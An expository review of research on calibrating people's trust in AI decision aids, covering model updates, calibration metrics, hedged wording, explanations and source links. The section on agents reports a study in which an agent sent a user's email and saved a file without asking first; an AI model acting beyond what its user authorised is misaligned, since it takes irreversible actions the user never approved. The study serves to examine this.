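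Updates to language models also introduce new errors. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports rates of more than 60% for some updates and tasks, and finds more new errors when the overall improvement is small. Some of its tasks, such as summarising, use a continuous score, so even a slight decline can count as an error. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied small open models. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 121 and 296, and the new versions failed on 17 to 40 of those. The new failures were not limited to problems that were hard for the old version, so users can't assume that an updated model is still reliable where the old one was strong. No single warning sign predicted the failures across all tasks and updates.

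*Update Opacity* (2026) points out that a supplier can retrain a system, redesign its interface or alter how people oversee it without users realising that it differs from the system they knew. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it perform worse.

A release note should therefore include a table like the one above, with a few examples that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A department can make its own table by running both versions on stored cases. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about new chatbot models, recommends keeping established models available during transitions where possible. Keeping them available would also give departments time to compare the versions.

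### Trust after an error

"Trust repair" usually means raising trust after a failure, which helps only if trust has fallen too far. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that false statements by language models had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. We can't tell from these answers who responded well, because that depends on what people believed before and how accurate their systems were. A repair works if it brings the user's estimate of the system's accuracy closer to its actual record on the kind of case in question.

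An apology for an error gives a doctor no evidence about whether the system's next answer will be correct. If she expects fewer errors because of the apology, her trust has increased without becoming more accurate. The apology may still be evidence of the supplier's honesty, especially if the supplier admitted the fault before anyone complained.

An explanation is more useful if it shows her where the error is likely to recur. If the aid missed a tumour because the image came from a portable scanner, she should trust it less on those images and about as much as before on others. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, cite a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's limitations and errors helped people avoid both over-reliance and disuse. *Assessing Policy Updates* cites a finding that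 merely telling users about an update can help restore trust after failures. This is less reassuring, because such a notice doesn't show that the supplier has fixed the fault.

If a supplier reruns the missed case to demonstrate the correction, a right answer proves little, because the developers may have adjusted the aid to that image. New cases of the same kind are better evidence. If the aid gets 30 out of 30 right, its true error rate on such cases is unlikely to be above 10%.

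Even a visible improvement may not restore trust. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who corrected a system's image detections trusted it less than people who did not, whether its accuracy then rose, fell or stayed the same. Correcting errors may have drawn people's attention to them. People who saw the system improve were more likely to agree that it was updating correctly than those who saw no change, but the study found no effect of the change in accuracy on trust.

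Kim and colleagues looked at cases in which an AI helps correct a human adviser's errors. Their 157 participants played students choosing courses with an adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid choice. Depending on the version, the adviser later found the mistake using a rule book, asked an AI to check the schedule, or worked with an AI that monitored the conversation and flagged the mistake. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

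The adviser's mistake lowered people's trust in the adviser and their willingness to use the adviser again. Trust in the AI did not rise significantly when it caught the mistake. This asymmetry could be reasonable, because people learn little from a success they already expected. The AI was also right every time it intervened, and the study had too few participants to rule out small effects.

The study did not compare trust with the long-run accuracy of the adviser or the AI, so it can't show whether people's trust became better calibrated. Lower trust made sense for someone who wanted to know how good the adviser was alone. Someone who only needs valid schedules should judge the adviser and the AI together, and the pair left no error uncorrected. A hospital should not assume that patients will trust its doctors or its software more after watching the software catch a doctor's mistake.

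### When the system acts for the user

An agent can do a task well and still do something its user did not authorise. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five tasks with invented documents and a test email account. They rated each task from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
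| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend an internship | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The researchers considered the assignment check the highest-stakes task, but the email worried students most. All 20 mentioned that the agent had sent it without asking. One had told the agent to send the email and still expected it to stop for a review. The paper calls this "delegation regret", meaning the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent acted without authorisation. In the planning task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file in their folder.

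The students couldn't recall an email once it reached another person, but they could check the agent's choice of assignment before submitting anything. The study can't separate the effect of an action being irreversible from the effect of other people seeing it. Students also rated the email task as the least successful, which may partly explain their lower trust. The sample was only 20 students from one university, so the size of the gap in the last column matters more than the exact figures.

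Users also need a list of the actions an agent may take alone, those it must show them first, and those it may not take at all, because an accuracy record doesn't show what the agent will do without asking. The earlier rule for checks can help sort these actions. Suppose a user would want to change one email in 50, and each mistake would take an hour to fix. If previews let her catch every mistake, they save time on average as long as each takes less than 72 seconds. A search that changes nothing needs no preview. The list should be short, because the paper warns that people may respond to complicated permissions by allowing too much or too little.

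### AI literacy training

Adjusting people's general trust in AI is a poor goal for AI literacy courses when systems differ in quality. Suppose staff expect 80% accuracy from two aids, but one is right 95% of the time and the other 65%, so each estimate is off by 15 points. A course about AI's failures might lower both estimates by 10 points. Staff would then be off by 25 points on the better aid and 5 points on the worse one, and their average error would still be 15 points.

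Knowing more about AI does not reliably make people's trust more accurate. In Ventura and colleagues' study, scores on an AI knowledge test did not predict trust in the skin-lesion system, though general propensity to trust did. The test had only five questions and low reliability, so it could have missed a real relationship. In the three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people with higher AI literacy initially expected higher accuracy, which helps only if the system is that accurate. Longoni and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI still carried distrust of one algorithm over to others.

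General warnings have limits too. *Assistant or Actor?* cites a study by Virk and Liu in which non-programmers often missed serious flaws in AI-generated analyses of code, even after being warned that the AI makes mistakes. The short tutorial in *Knowing About Knowing* had no significant overall effect. A full course in AI literacy might do more than a warning or a short tutorial.

A course could teach staff to ask how accurate a system has been on their own kind of case, which version they are using, and what it may do without permission. To test the course, the trainer can ask staff before and afterwards how accurate they expect two systems of different quality to be. If the course helped, each estimate should move closer to that system's recorded accuracy. If both estimates simply fall, staff have become more suspicious of AI and no better at judging either system.

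## Showing how sure the system is of each claim

A doctor can learn from an accuracy record how often an aid is right on a kind of case, but not which of today's twenty routine answers is wrong. Many systems therefore attach a confidence level to each claim, such as "90%" or "fairly sure". How useful these levels are depends on two properties that people easily confuse.

Model calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Discrimination is how well it gives correct claims higher confidence than incorrect ones. Suppose three aids each make 1,000 claims and each get 800 right.

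| Aid | Confidence shown | Share actually right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% on every claim | 80% |
| B | 96% on 500 claims, 64% on 500 | 96% and 64% |
| C | 99% on 500 claims, 90% on 500 | 96% and 64% |

Aid A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a doctor choose which claims to check. If she has time to check 500, she will find about 100 of its 200 errors. With aid B, she would check the 500 claims marked 64% and find 180 errors. Aid C sorts its claims the same way as B, so it is just as useful to a doctor who has learned that the claims it marks 90% are right only 64% of the time. If she takes the 90% at face value, she will check too few claims.

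The supplier can fix aid C by changing its labels, but not aid A, because aid A gives every claim the same confidence score. A buyer who hears that an aid's confidence scores are calibrated should therefore ask how much the scores differ between right and wrong claims.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error, which Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, define along with several alternatives. An evaluator sorts claims into bins by their stated confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of claims that were right:

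expected calibration error = sum over bins of (claims in the bin / all claims) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose an aid marks 100 claims 90%, and 72 of them are right. The gap in that bin is 18 percentage points. Two more bins complete the record:

| Stated confidence | Claims | Right | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 100 | 72 (72%) | 18 points |
| 70% | 200 | 130 (65%) | 5 points |
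| 50% | 200 | 104 (52%) | 2 points |

The error is 0.2 × 18 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.4 points. This is much smaller than the 18-point gap for claims marked 90%, which are the ones people are most likely to accept. The maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap, would be 18 points. Neither measure shows whether the aid is overconfident or underconfident, so a report should include the table as well.

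Small bins make calibration error look larger than it is. If a perfectly calibrated aid assigns 90% confidence to only ten claims, chance alone will make the share that are correct differ from 90% by an average of 7 points.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination separately from calibration. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right claim and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

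| Aid | Expected calibration error | AUC | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| B | 0 | 0.75 | 0.134 |
| C | 14.5 points | 0.75 | 0.169 |

Aid C has a worse Brier score than aid A, but C is far more useful to anyone who knows how to read its labels.

### Better trust without better decisions

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They practised on 20 cases with feedback. For each of 40 more cases, they gave their own answer, then chose between it and a model's. Some saw the model's confidence as a frequency, such as "correct 8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

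Participants who weren't shown the model's confidence switched to the model about as often when it was unsure as when it was sure. Those who were shown it switched much more often when it was above 80%, even if they had to decide whether to hand over the case without seeing the model's answer. Showing the confidence therefore improved trust calibration, but it did not make the final answers measurably more accurate. With only nine people in each of its eight versions, the experiment could have missed a small gain in accuracy.

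Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants were not accurate enough to improve on the model's predictions where it was unsure. They were right in 65% of cases and the model in 75%, and they were less accurate than the model at every level of its confidence. Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them. Where the model was confident, they seldom disagreed with it, so following it more often changed few answers.

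A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Carla and Dan are equally accurate overall and use the same aid:

| | Aid sure (500 cases) | Aid unsure (500 cases) | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aid alone | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Carla alone | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Dan alone | 60% | 70% | 65% |

Both follow the aid when it is sure and their own judgment when it isn't. Dan's accuracy rises to 82.5%, an example of complementarity. Carla's rises only to 72.5%, and she would have done better by always following the aid. Both would look equally good in a study of trust calibration. Before showing confidence scores to staff, a department should therefore measure how accurate staff are on their own in cases where the aid is unsure. If they are no better than the aid in those cases, they need a better source of information, such as a second scan or a specialist, which they can use when the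 score is low.

### Does calibration change what people do?

Nizri and colleagues tested whether people respond differently to a calibrated model. In one experiment, 150 people saw 20 rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve each of 20 loans, before and after seeing the model's estimate of the chance that the borrower would repay. Participants in both experiments learned the outcome of each case. Calibrating the models cut their expected calibration error from 8.9 to 0.8 points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 points for loans, but hardly changed their accuracy.

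Participants trusted the calibrated and uncalibrated models about equally, and their actions followed both about equally closely. This is not very surprising, because the uncalibrated models were less than 10 points off on average, and 20 cases are too few for participants to notice an error of that size.

People's actions did follow the predictions more closely in both experiments when the calibrated figures were exaggerated, so that an event with an 80% chance might appear as 90%. The researchers based this adjustment on prospect theory, a theory of choice by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky. According to the theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the settings used in the study, they would treat a stated 90% like about 79%.

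The study did not report whether decisions improved, and the adjustment undoes the calibration. A doctor who accepts claims only when they are more than 95% likely to be right needs the true probability, and an exaggerated one will lead her to accept claims she should have checked. However, Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI's displayed confidence was exaggerated. That makes sense if people would otherwise reject too much good advice, as they did in most of the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed.

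Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found a much larger effect of confidence on accuracy. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right on half the puzzles, whereas people in an earlier pilot had solved about 26% alone.

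On eight puzzles the label was helpful, with high confidence on right advice or low confidence on wrong advice. On seven it was misleading, and on the other five it was "medium". Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points with helpful labels and by 2 with misleading ones. When labels were misleading, people gave up more right answers for wrong advice and kept far more wrong answers despite right advice. The odds ratio for sticking to a wrong first answer, described earlier, was 6.29 with misleading labels and 0.54 with helpful ones.

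The helpful labels, which the paper calls "calibrated", are closer to perfect discrimination because they never give a wrong answer high confidence. A real product can't achieve that, since even a calibrated system is wrong on one in ten of the claims it marks 90%, so 20 points is more than most departments should hope for. The two sets also contained different puzzles, shown to everyone in the same order, so the puzzles may account for some of the difference.

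Nearly as many labels in this experiment were misleading as helpful, so overall they gave participants almost no useful information, but participants followed them anyway. They also rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 out of 4), while helpful labels scored only slightly higher than misleading ones (2.21 against 2.09). A supplier who relies on user ratings will therefore be tempted to present a product's advice as more certain than it is.

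### When the person knows something the system doesn't

A calibrated confidence is right on average across all the people and cases in which it appears. A doctor who has examined the patient has more information, so that average may not fit the case in front of her. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that a sensible person can therefore be unable to make the best decisions with a perfectly calibrated aid. A sensible person here is one whose decision never changes from treating to not treating because her own confidence or the aid's is higher.

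In a hypothetical example, a doctor sees 400 patients. For each one, she first notes whether her suspicion of a disease is low or high, and the aid then estimates the chance of disease at 40% or 60%. Each of the four combinations covers 100 patients, and the table shows how many of them have the disease.

| Doctor's suspicion | Aid shows 40% | Aid shows 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 10 | 80 |
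| High | 70 | 40 |

The aid is calibrated, since 80 of the 200 patients it marks 40% are ill, as are 120 of the 200 it marks 60%. The doctor's suspicion is informative too. But when the aid gives 60% and the doctor also suspects disease, only 40% of the patients have it. Perhaps an old scar often misleads both the doctor and the aid, whereas a sign that only one of them detects is usually real.

If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best rule is to treat patients when only the doctor or only the aid suspects disease. That gives the right decision for 300 of the 400. No doctor would think of this rule without seeing the table, because it means not treating a patient when the aid shares her suspicion. The best sensible rule is to treat whenever at least one of them suspects disease, which is right for 280.

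The condition that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez add is called human alignment. Let *h* be the person's confidence that the patient has the disease before she sees the aid's, and *b* the aid's confidence. For any two groups of cases:

if *h* ≤ *h′* and *b* ≤ *b′*, then P(disease | *h*, *b*) ≤ P(disease | *h′*, *b′*)

In words, if both are at least as confident about one group of patients as about another, the disease must be at least as common in the first group. When this condition holds, some sensible rule is the best possible, and when it nearly holds, some sensible rule is nearly the best.

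One way to meet the condition is to calibrate the aid separately for each level of the person's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, when the doctor's suspicion is high, the aid would show 70% where it used to show 40%, and 40% where it used to show 60%. When her suspicion is low, it would replace those same figures with 10% and 80%. She could then treat everyone above 50% and get all 300 right. This requires her to enter her own view first, and the developer to have enough past cases with known outcomes at each level of suspicion.

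The evidence that alignment improves real decisions is suggestive. In the 2023 paper, the researchers reanalysed about 15,000 predictions by 471 people on four tasks. People with AI help beat the AI alone only at recognising cities from photographs, the task with the fewest violations of alignment. But the four tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers advise caution.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, followed this with an experiment on 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, then saw an AI's probability of red and could change their guess. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI. For one group, the researchers reduced alignment by choosing the 21 cards so that piles looked less red than they were when they had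 more red than the AI's probability implied, and redder when they had less. When participants' first guess was poor, those in the other two groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the less aligned group.

That comparison has a weakness, because the researchers changed alignment by changing what people saw. Participants in the poorly aligned group saw misleading evidence, which could have hurt their decisions whatever the AI showed. A fourth group provides a better test, because its members saw cards chosen in the same misleading way, but with the AI's figures recalibrated to align better with participants' confidence. Recalibration cut the largest violation of alignment from 20 points to 12 and improved final guesses by only about 2 points. A more thorough correction might do better, but nobody has shown that yet.

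Alignment may also make it easier to learn how to use an aid. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, point out that with an aligned aid, a person needs only one cutoff for each level of her own confidence. If she distinguishes three levels and the aid shows ten, she has three cutoffs to learn. Without alignment, she may have to learn separately what to do in each of the 30 combinations. The paper proves that losses during learning can grow with the number of combinations in general, but don't grow with the number of AI levels when alignment is perfect. The proof assumes that the learner is an algorithm that always finds out what the right decision would have been, which doctors often don't find out.

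### Confidence in words

Language models usually express doubt in words, if they express it at all. Readers do respond. *Relying on the Unreliable* measured how often people would rely on an answer after different openings, and its results include these:

| Opening | *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024): share who would rely on it |
| --- | --- |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
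| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 answers for each phrase, so small differences mean little. But the gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" is probably real, and few developers would have predicted it. "I'm not sure" was the most common hedge from the chat models in the study. If a model uses it for answers that are right 60% of the time, readers who have no better source will reject many correct answers.

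*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), by Steyvers and colleagues, describes two gaps between a model and its readers. The calibration gap is the difference between readers' confidence in an answer and the model's confidence in it. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well readers and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. In the experiments, explanations containing "I am not sure" made readers less confident than ones containing "I am somewhat sure", for every model and question type tested. Readers therefore understood the words, and could use them if they matched the model's confidence.

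Readers were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which answers were right. In the terms used earlier, length was a cue with weight but no validity. A developer who adds a hedge to an answer but also lengthens the explanation may cancel the hedge's effect.

Getting a model to choose the right words is harder. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) found that models tended to answer decisively even when they were uncertain. One remedy is to prompt for better wording, as in *MetaFaith* (2025), whose instructions tell a model to consider its confidence before each assertion and word the assertion to match. One version allows filler words such as "uh" and "I guess" if they fit the model's confidence. Such instructions need testing, because they can change the tone of every answer without making hedges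 any more likely to appear where the model is wrong.

Suppliers have since replaced many of the models in these studies, so a department should test the one it uses. It can ask the model 200 questions of the kind its staff ask, with known answers, and have someone who doesn't know which responses are right sort them into hedged and plain. Suppose 60 responses are hedged, of which 42 are right, and 140 are plain, of which 105 are right. The hedged answers are right 70% of the time and the plain ones 75%, so the hedges are nearly useless. If the figures were 40% and 90%, staff should learn to take the hedges seriously.

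A second test is to ask the model each question ten times. If it gives four different answers but states each one flatly, its wording doesn't reflect how uncertain it is. Ten identical answers don't show that the model is right, since it can repeat the same mistake.

Developers can make wording consistent by restricting a model to a few phrases and telling users how often answers with each phrase have been right. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) shows one way to collect candidate phrases. For each question, the researchers had a model write 50 responses about the same answer, ten at each of five levels from high confidence to a refusal to reply. People then annotated the responses. A department could ask its own staff what percentage each phrase suggests and keep the phrases they agree on.

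### Highlighting doubtful passages

One confidence score for a whole page of text can't show which sentence is doubtful, so some tools colour the passages a model is least sure of. The simplest method uses the probability the model assigned to each word. But these probabilities partly measure uncertainty about phrasing, so the colours may mark the wrong passages. For example, a model may split its probability between "twice a day" and "every twelve hours", which are both right, and assign a high probability to a wrong dose.

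In the earlier example of long answers, 50 of the 500 claims were wrong. Suppose a good highlighting tool colours 30 of the wrong claims and 45 of the right ones. A doctor who thoroughly checks those 75 claims will find 30 errors, compared with 7 or 8 if she had checked 75 at random. The 425 uncoloured claims still contain 20 errors, or about one in 21. If she would normally have caught half of those by reading carefully, but now skims the uncoloured claims, she misses 10 errors she would otherwise have found. She still catches more errors overall than she would without the tool, but with a weaker tool she could catch fewer.

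This is why a trial of highlighting has to count the errors people miss in unhighlighted text as well as those they find in highlighted text. It should also include a version with the same amount of highlighting in random places. If readers do equally well with that version, the highlighting is only slowing them down.

### Estimates from outside the system

A separate program can also estimate when to rely on a system, using the person's record as well as the system's. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, use an algorithm that chooses an option based on the details of a case, then adjusts according to the result. Theirs uses the facts of the case, the opinions of the person and the AI, and the decision they reached together. It estimates the best answer and marks each opinion that differs from it as one not to trust.

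They reran three published experiments with this program and report that the reward earned rose by 10% to 38%. In the study of 21 endoscopists mentioned earlier, their totals imply that the doctors were right about 80% of the time alone and 85% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. The best version of the program reached 96%.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. In the speed-dating data from Lu and Yin's first experiment, the AI was right in 70% of cases, and the program reached 94% in one group. But the participants had all judged the same 30 cases, so each case appeared about 80 times in that group's data. The program may have learned the answers to those cases instead of whom to trust. The researchers also tried three algorithms, and a different one did best on each dataset. One that did best on another dataset was right only 40% of the time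 on the speed-dating data, and a department choosing in advance could have picked it.

No live users took part, so the study can't show whether people would follow the program's marks. It also assumes that every outcome is known immediately, which is rarely true in a hospital. Even if the program worked perfectly, it would be a second AI whose claims users had to accept or reject. Henrique and Santos present it as a concept for later testing. For now, a simple table of past accuracy, split by the aid's confidence and the doctor's, is easier to check.

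### Number, words, colour or silence

The choice depends on what the user will do with the information.

| Display | Suits | Fails when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | People who weigh the risk of an error against the effort of a check | Nobody has tested the figures on local cases, or all the figures are nearly the same |
| Words | Conversation, and users who find percentages difficult | The phrase means different things to different readers, or the model hedges out of habit |
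| Colour | Long texts with a few doubtful passages | Most of the text is coloured, or readers stop checking the rest |
| Silence | Systems whose confidence doesn't discriminate | Readers take the absence of a warning as a sign of certainty |

A confidence percentage works best when shown with the system's track record, such as "marked 90%; right in 72 of the last 100 cases like this". Words and colours can show the same information if a key gives the track record for each phrase or shade. Colour also needs a second signal, such as underlining, for readers who can't distinguish the shades.

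A developer can show every answer without a confidence figure, or have the system withhold answers when it is unsure. The first is the honest choice for aid A, whose constant "80%" belongs in the introduction to the product. If aid B withheld the 500 claims it marks 64%, the remaining claims would be right 96% of the time. This would help someone like Dan if he would otherwise have followed the aid on the withheld claims, but Carla would lose advice more accurate than her own judgment.

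## Explanations, sources and prompts to think

A doctor who sees "64%" beside a claim knows she should check it, but the figure doesn't help her do so. Developers often add reasons for the claim or links to sources, and some make users pause before accepting it. They hope users will spot bad reasons and reject the claims that depend on them.

### Explanations that persuade people either way

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, showed how this hope can fail. They noticed that explanations had improved decisions in studies where the AI was much more accurate than people, as in the hotel-review experiment described earlier. In those studies, anything that made people follow the AI more often would have looked helpful.

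They therefore ran experiments with 1,626 people and AIs about as accurate as the participants. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and to answer the law-school questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually highlighting of the words that had most influenced the AI. For the law-school questions, it was a sentence or two of argument adapted from a textbook or written by a researcher.

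On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. The AI alone was right 84% of the time. No type of explanation made people significantly more accurate than seeing just the AI's answer and confidence in any task. On beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted more of its answers in both cases.

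If a person and an AI are equally accurate on yes/no questions, the AI is right in exactly half of their disagreements. If the person becomes more willing to accept the AI's advice, by the same amount whether it is right or wrong, she gains as many right answers as she loses.

On book reviews, by contrast, highlighting words that supported the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, so the AI's mistakes may have been obvious enough to make them wary. But the AI was wrong on only 8 of the 50 reviews in each set and 7 of the 20 law-school questions, so a few unusual items could explain the difference between tasks.

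### What makes a check cheap

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. Suppose an AI claims that there is a route through a maze. Without an explanation, a person has to search the maze to check the claim. If the AI draws its route, she only has to follow the line to the exit and check that it crosses no walls. If the line does cross a wall, there may still be another route.

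Suppose she needs 120 seconds to solve a maze and ten seconds to follow a line, and the AI's route is right four times in five. If she follows every line and solves only the mazes where it crosses a wall, she spends an average of 34 seconds per maze. If the route is instead a list of directions that takes 100 seconds to trace, she spends an average of 124 seconds, slightly more than she would without the AI.

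Highlighting text can help a reader check an AI's answer. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, an AI can highlight "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopaedia, which settles the question. If the AI calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. An explanation that exposes bad reasoning may not save time either, because the answer could still be right for other reasons and the reader has to work it out herself.

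Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed verification. Explanations had helped people and AI achieve complementarity in all five cases that allowed it and in none of the other 24. This split is suspiciously clean, since the results were already public when Fok and Weld sorted them. They also count a trivia experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber as a success, although Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had listed it as a case without complementarity.

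Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, because they varied how hard the answers were to check. Across five studies, 731 people chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with AI advice that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the proposed route, which crossed a wall when the advice was wrong.

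In small and medium mazes, drawing the route made no reliable difference to how often people accepted wrong advice. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it made people accept wrong advice less often. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation. People also accepted less wrong advice when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. These results support the earlier explanation that people often accept wrong advice to save effort.

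In one version, seen by only 15 people, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. A real system that could detect its own illegal moves would presumably not recommend them. The researchers also expected the drawn route to make less difference to people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. They found no such pattern in the largest mazes, and only an exploratory analysis suggested one in the medium mazes.

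Many real questions have no equivalent of the drawn line; nothing on a form, for example, can prove that a defendant will reoffend. But developers can often make part of a check easier. When an aid flags a possible tumour, it can display a scan from three years ago beside the new one, so that the radiologist can see in seconds whether the shadow was there before. Highlighting the shadow would only show her what she can already see.

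### Explanations and links in chatbot answers

Language models usually explain their answers even when nobody asks. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how these explanations affect people. They gave 308 American adults eight questions each, with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from "Theta", a fictional assistant that was right half the time, with or without a paragraph of explanation and three links to sources.

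| Shown with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Explanations led people to follow more answers, whether right or wrong. Links led them to follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones, though they still followed 68% of the wrong ones. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, which may be why participants followed wrong answers more often than right ones when they saw no explanation or links.

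The best format depends on how accurate the assistant is. With Theta, links alone gave the most right answers (53%), just ahead of links with an explanation (52%). If people responded the same way to an assistant that was right 90% of the time, links with an explanation would give 74% right answers and links alone 69%. The two formats would do equally well if the assistant were right about 57% of the time. People might respond differently to a better assistant, so this calculation can help a developer decide what to test, but it isn't enough to decide what to release.

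The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the chosen answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The results read much like ChatGPT's ordinary answers. In an earlier part of the study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and many took its explanations as an account of how it had reached its answers, although they are only arguments for those answers.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People followed wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it didn't. The contradictions were accidental and affected only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.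 Software that points out contradictions could help readers, but it would miss any error that a model makes consistently.

### Whether people open the sources

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. People who open links may be more careful anyway, so reading the sources may not explain the whole difference. Those who opened links also spent about a minute longer on the question. The sources were real, relevant and generally accurate, but people who opened them still followed the wrong answer 63% of the time.

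Clicking was also rare in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a more recent study of several chatbots. Rates of clicking on references or hovering over them stayed below 25% on every platform and were highest on ChatGPT, at about 12% for clicking and 22% for hovering. Users were generally satisfied with the answers, even on platforms whose references were less accurate. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) cites earlier research in which summaries and similar features on search pages reduced clicks on the results.

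Leaving a link unopened can be sensible if an error would do little harm, but it is a mistake to treat the link itself as proof. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that how often a chatbot cited sources did not predict how accurate it was. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate (84.7%) but the third-highest accuracy (93.7%), while GPT-5 had the second-highest citation rate (97.8%) but ranked fifth for accuracy (85.0%). Citation rate is therefore a poor cue for choosing between chatbots.

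Since people hover more than they click, developers could show the relevant passage beside the answer. One design in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) opens a panel with excerpts from the cited page when the reader clicks a citation. This makes a claim easier to check, provided that the passage supports it. A department can test a product by taking 50 cited claims and recording how many of the displayed passages support them and how long a reader takes to decide.

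### Making people think first

Making advice easy to check doesn't help people who never check it. Some designs therefore make people think before they can accept advice, an approach called cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied designs that made users answer first, wait, or ask for the advice if they wanted it. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, cognitive forcing reduced how often people accepted wrong advice, but also how often they accepted right advice. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

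Accepting AI advice less often overall can make decisions worse. If forcing lowered both of Anna's acceptance rates from 65% to 50%, she would over-rely on the AI less, but she would also get fewer answers right, 750 in 1,000 instead of 765.

Each design has a drawback. Someone who has to answer first does the full work on every case and may then defend her answer. A ten-second wait adds 33 minutes to a day with 200 cases. If users have to ask for advice, those who overrate themselves may never ask. Fok and Weld suggest that forcing may work better with explanations that people can verify easily, because users then have something useful to do with the time.

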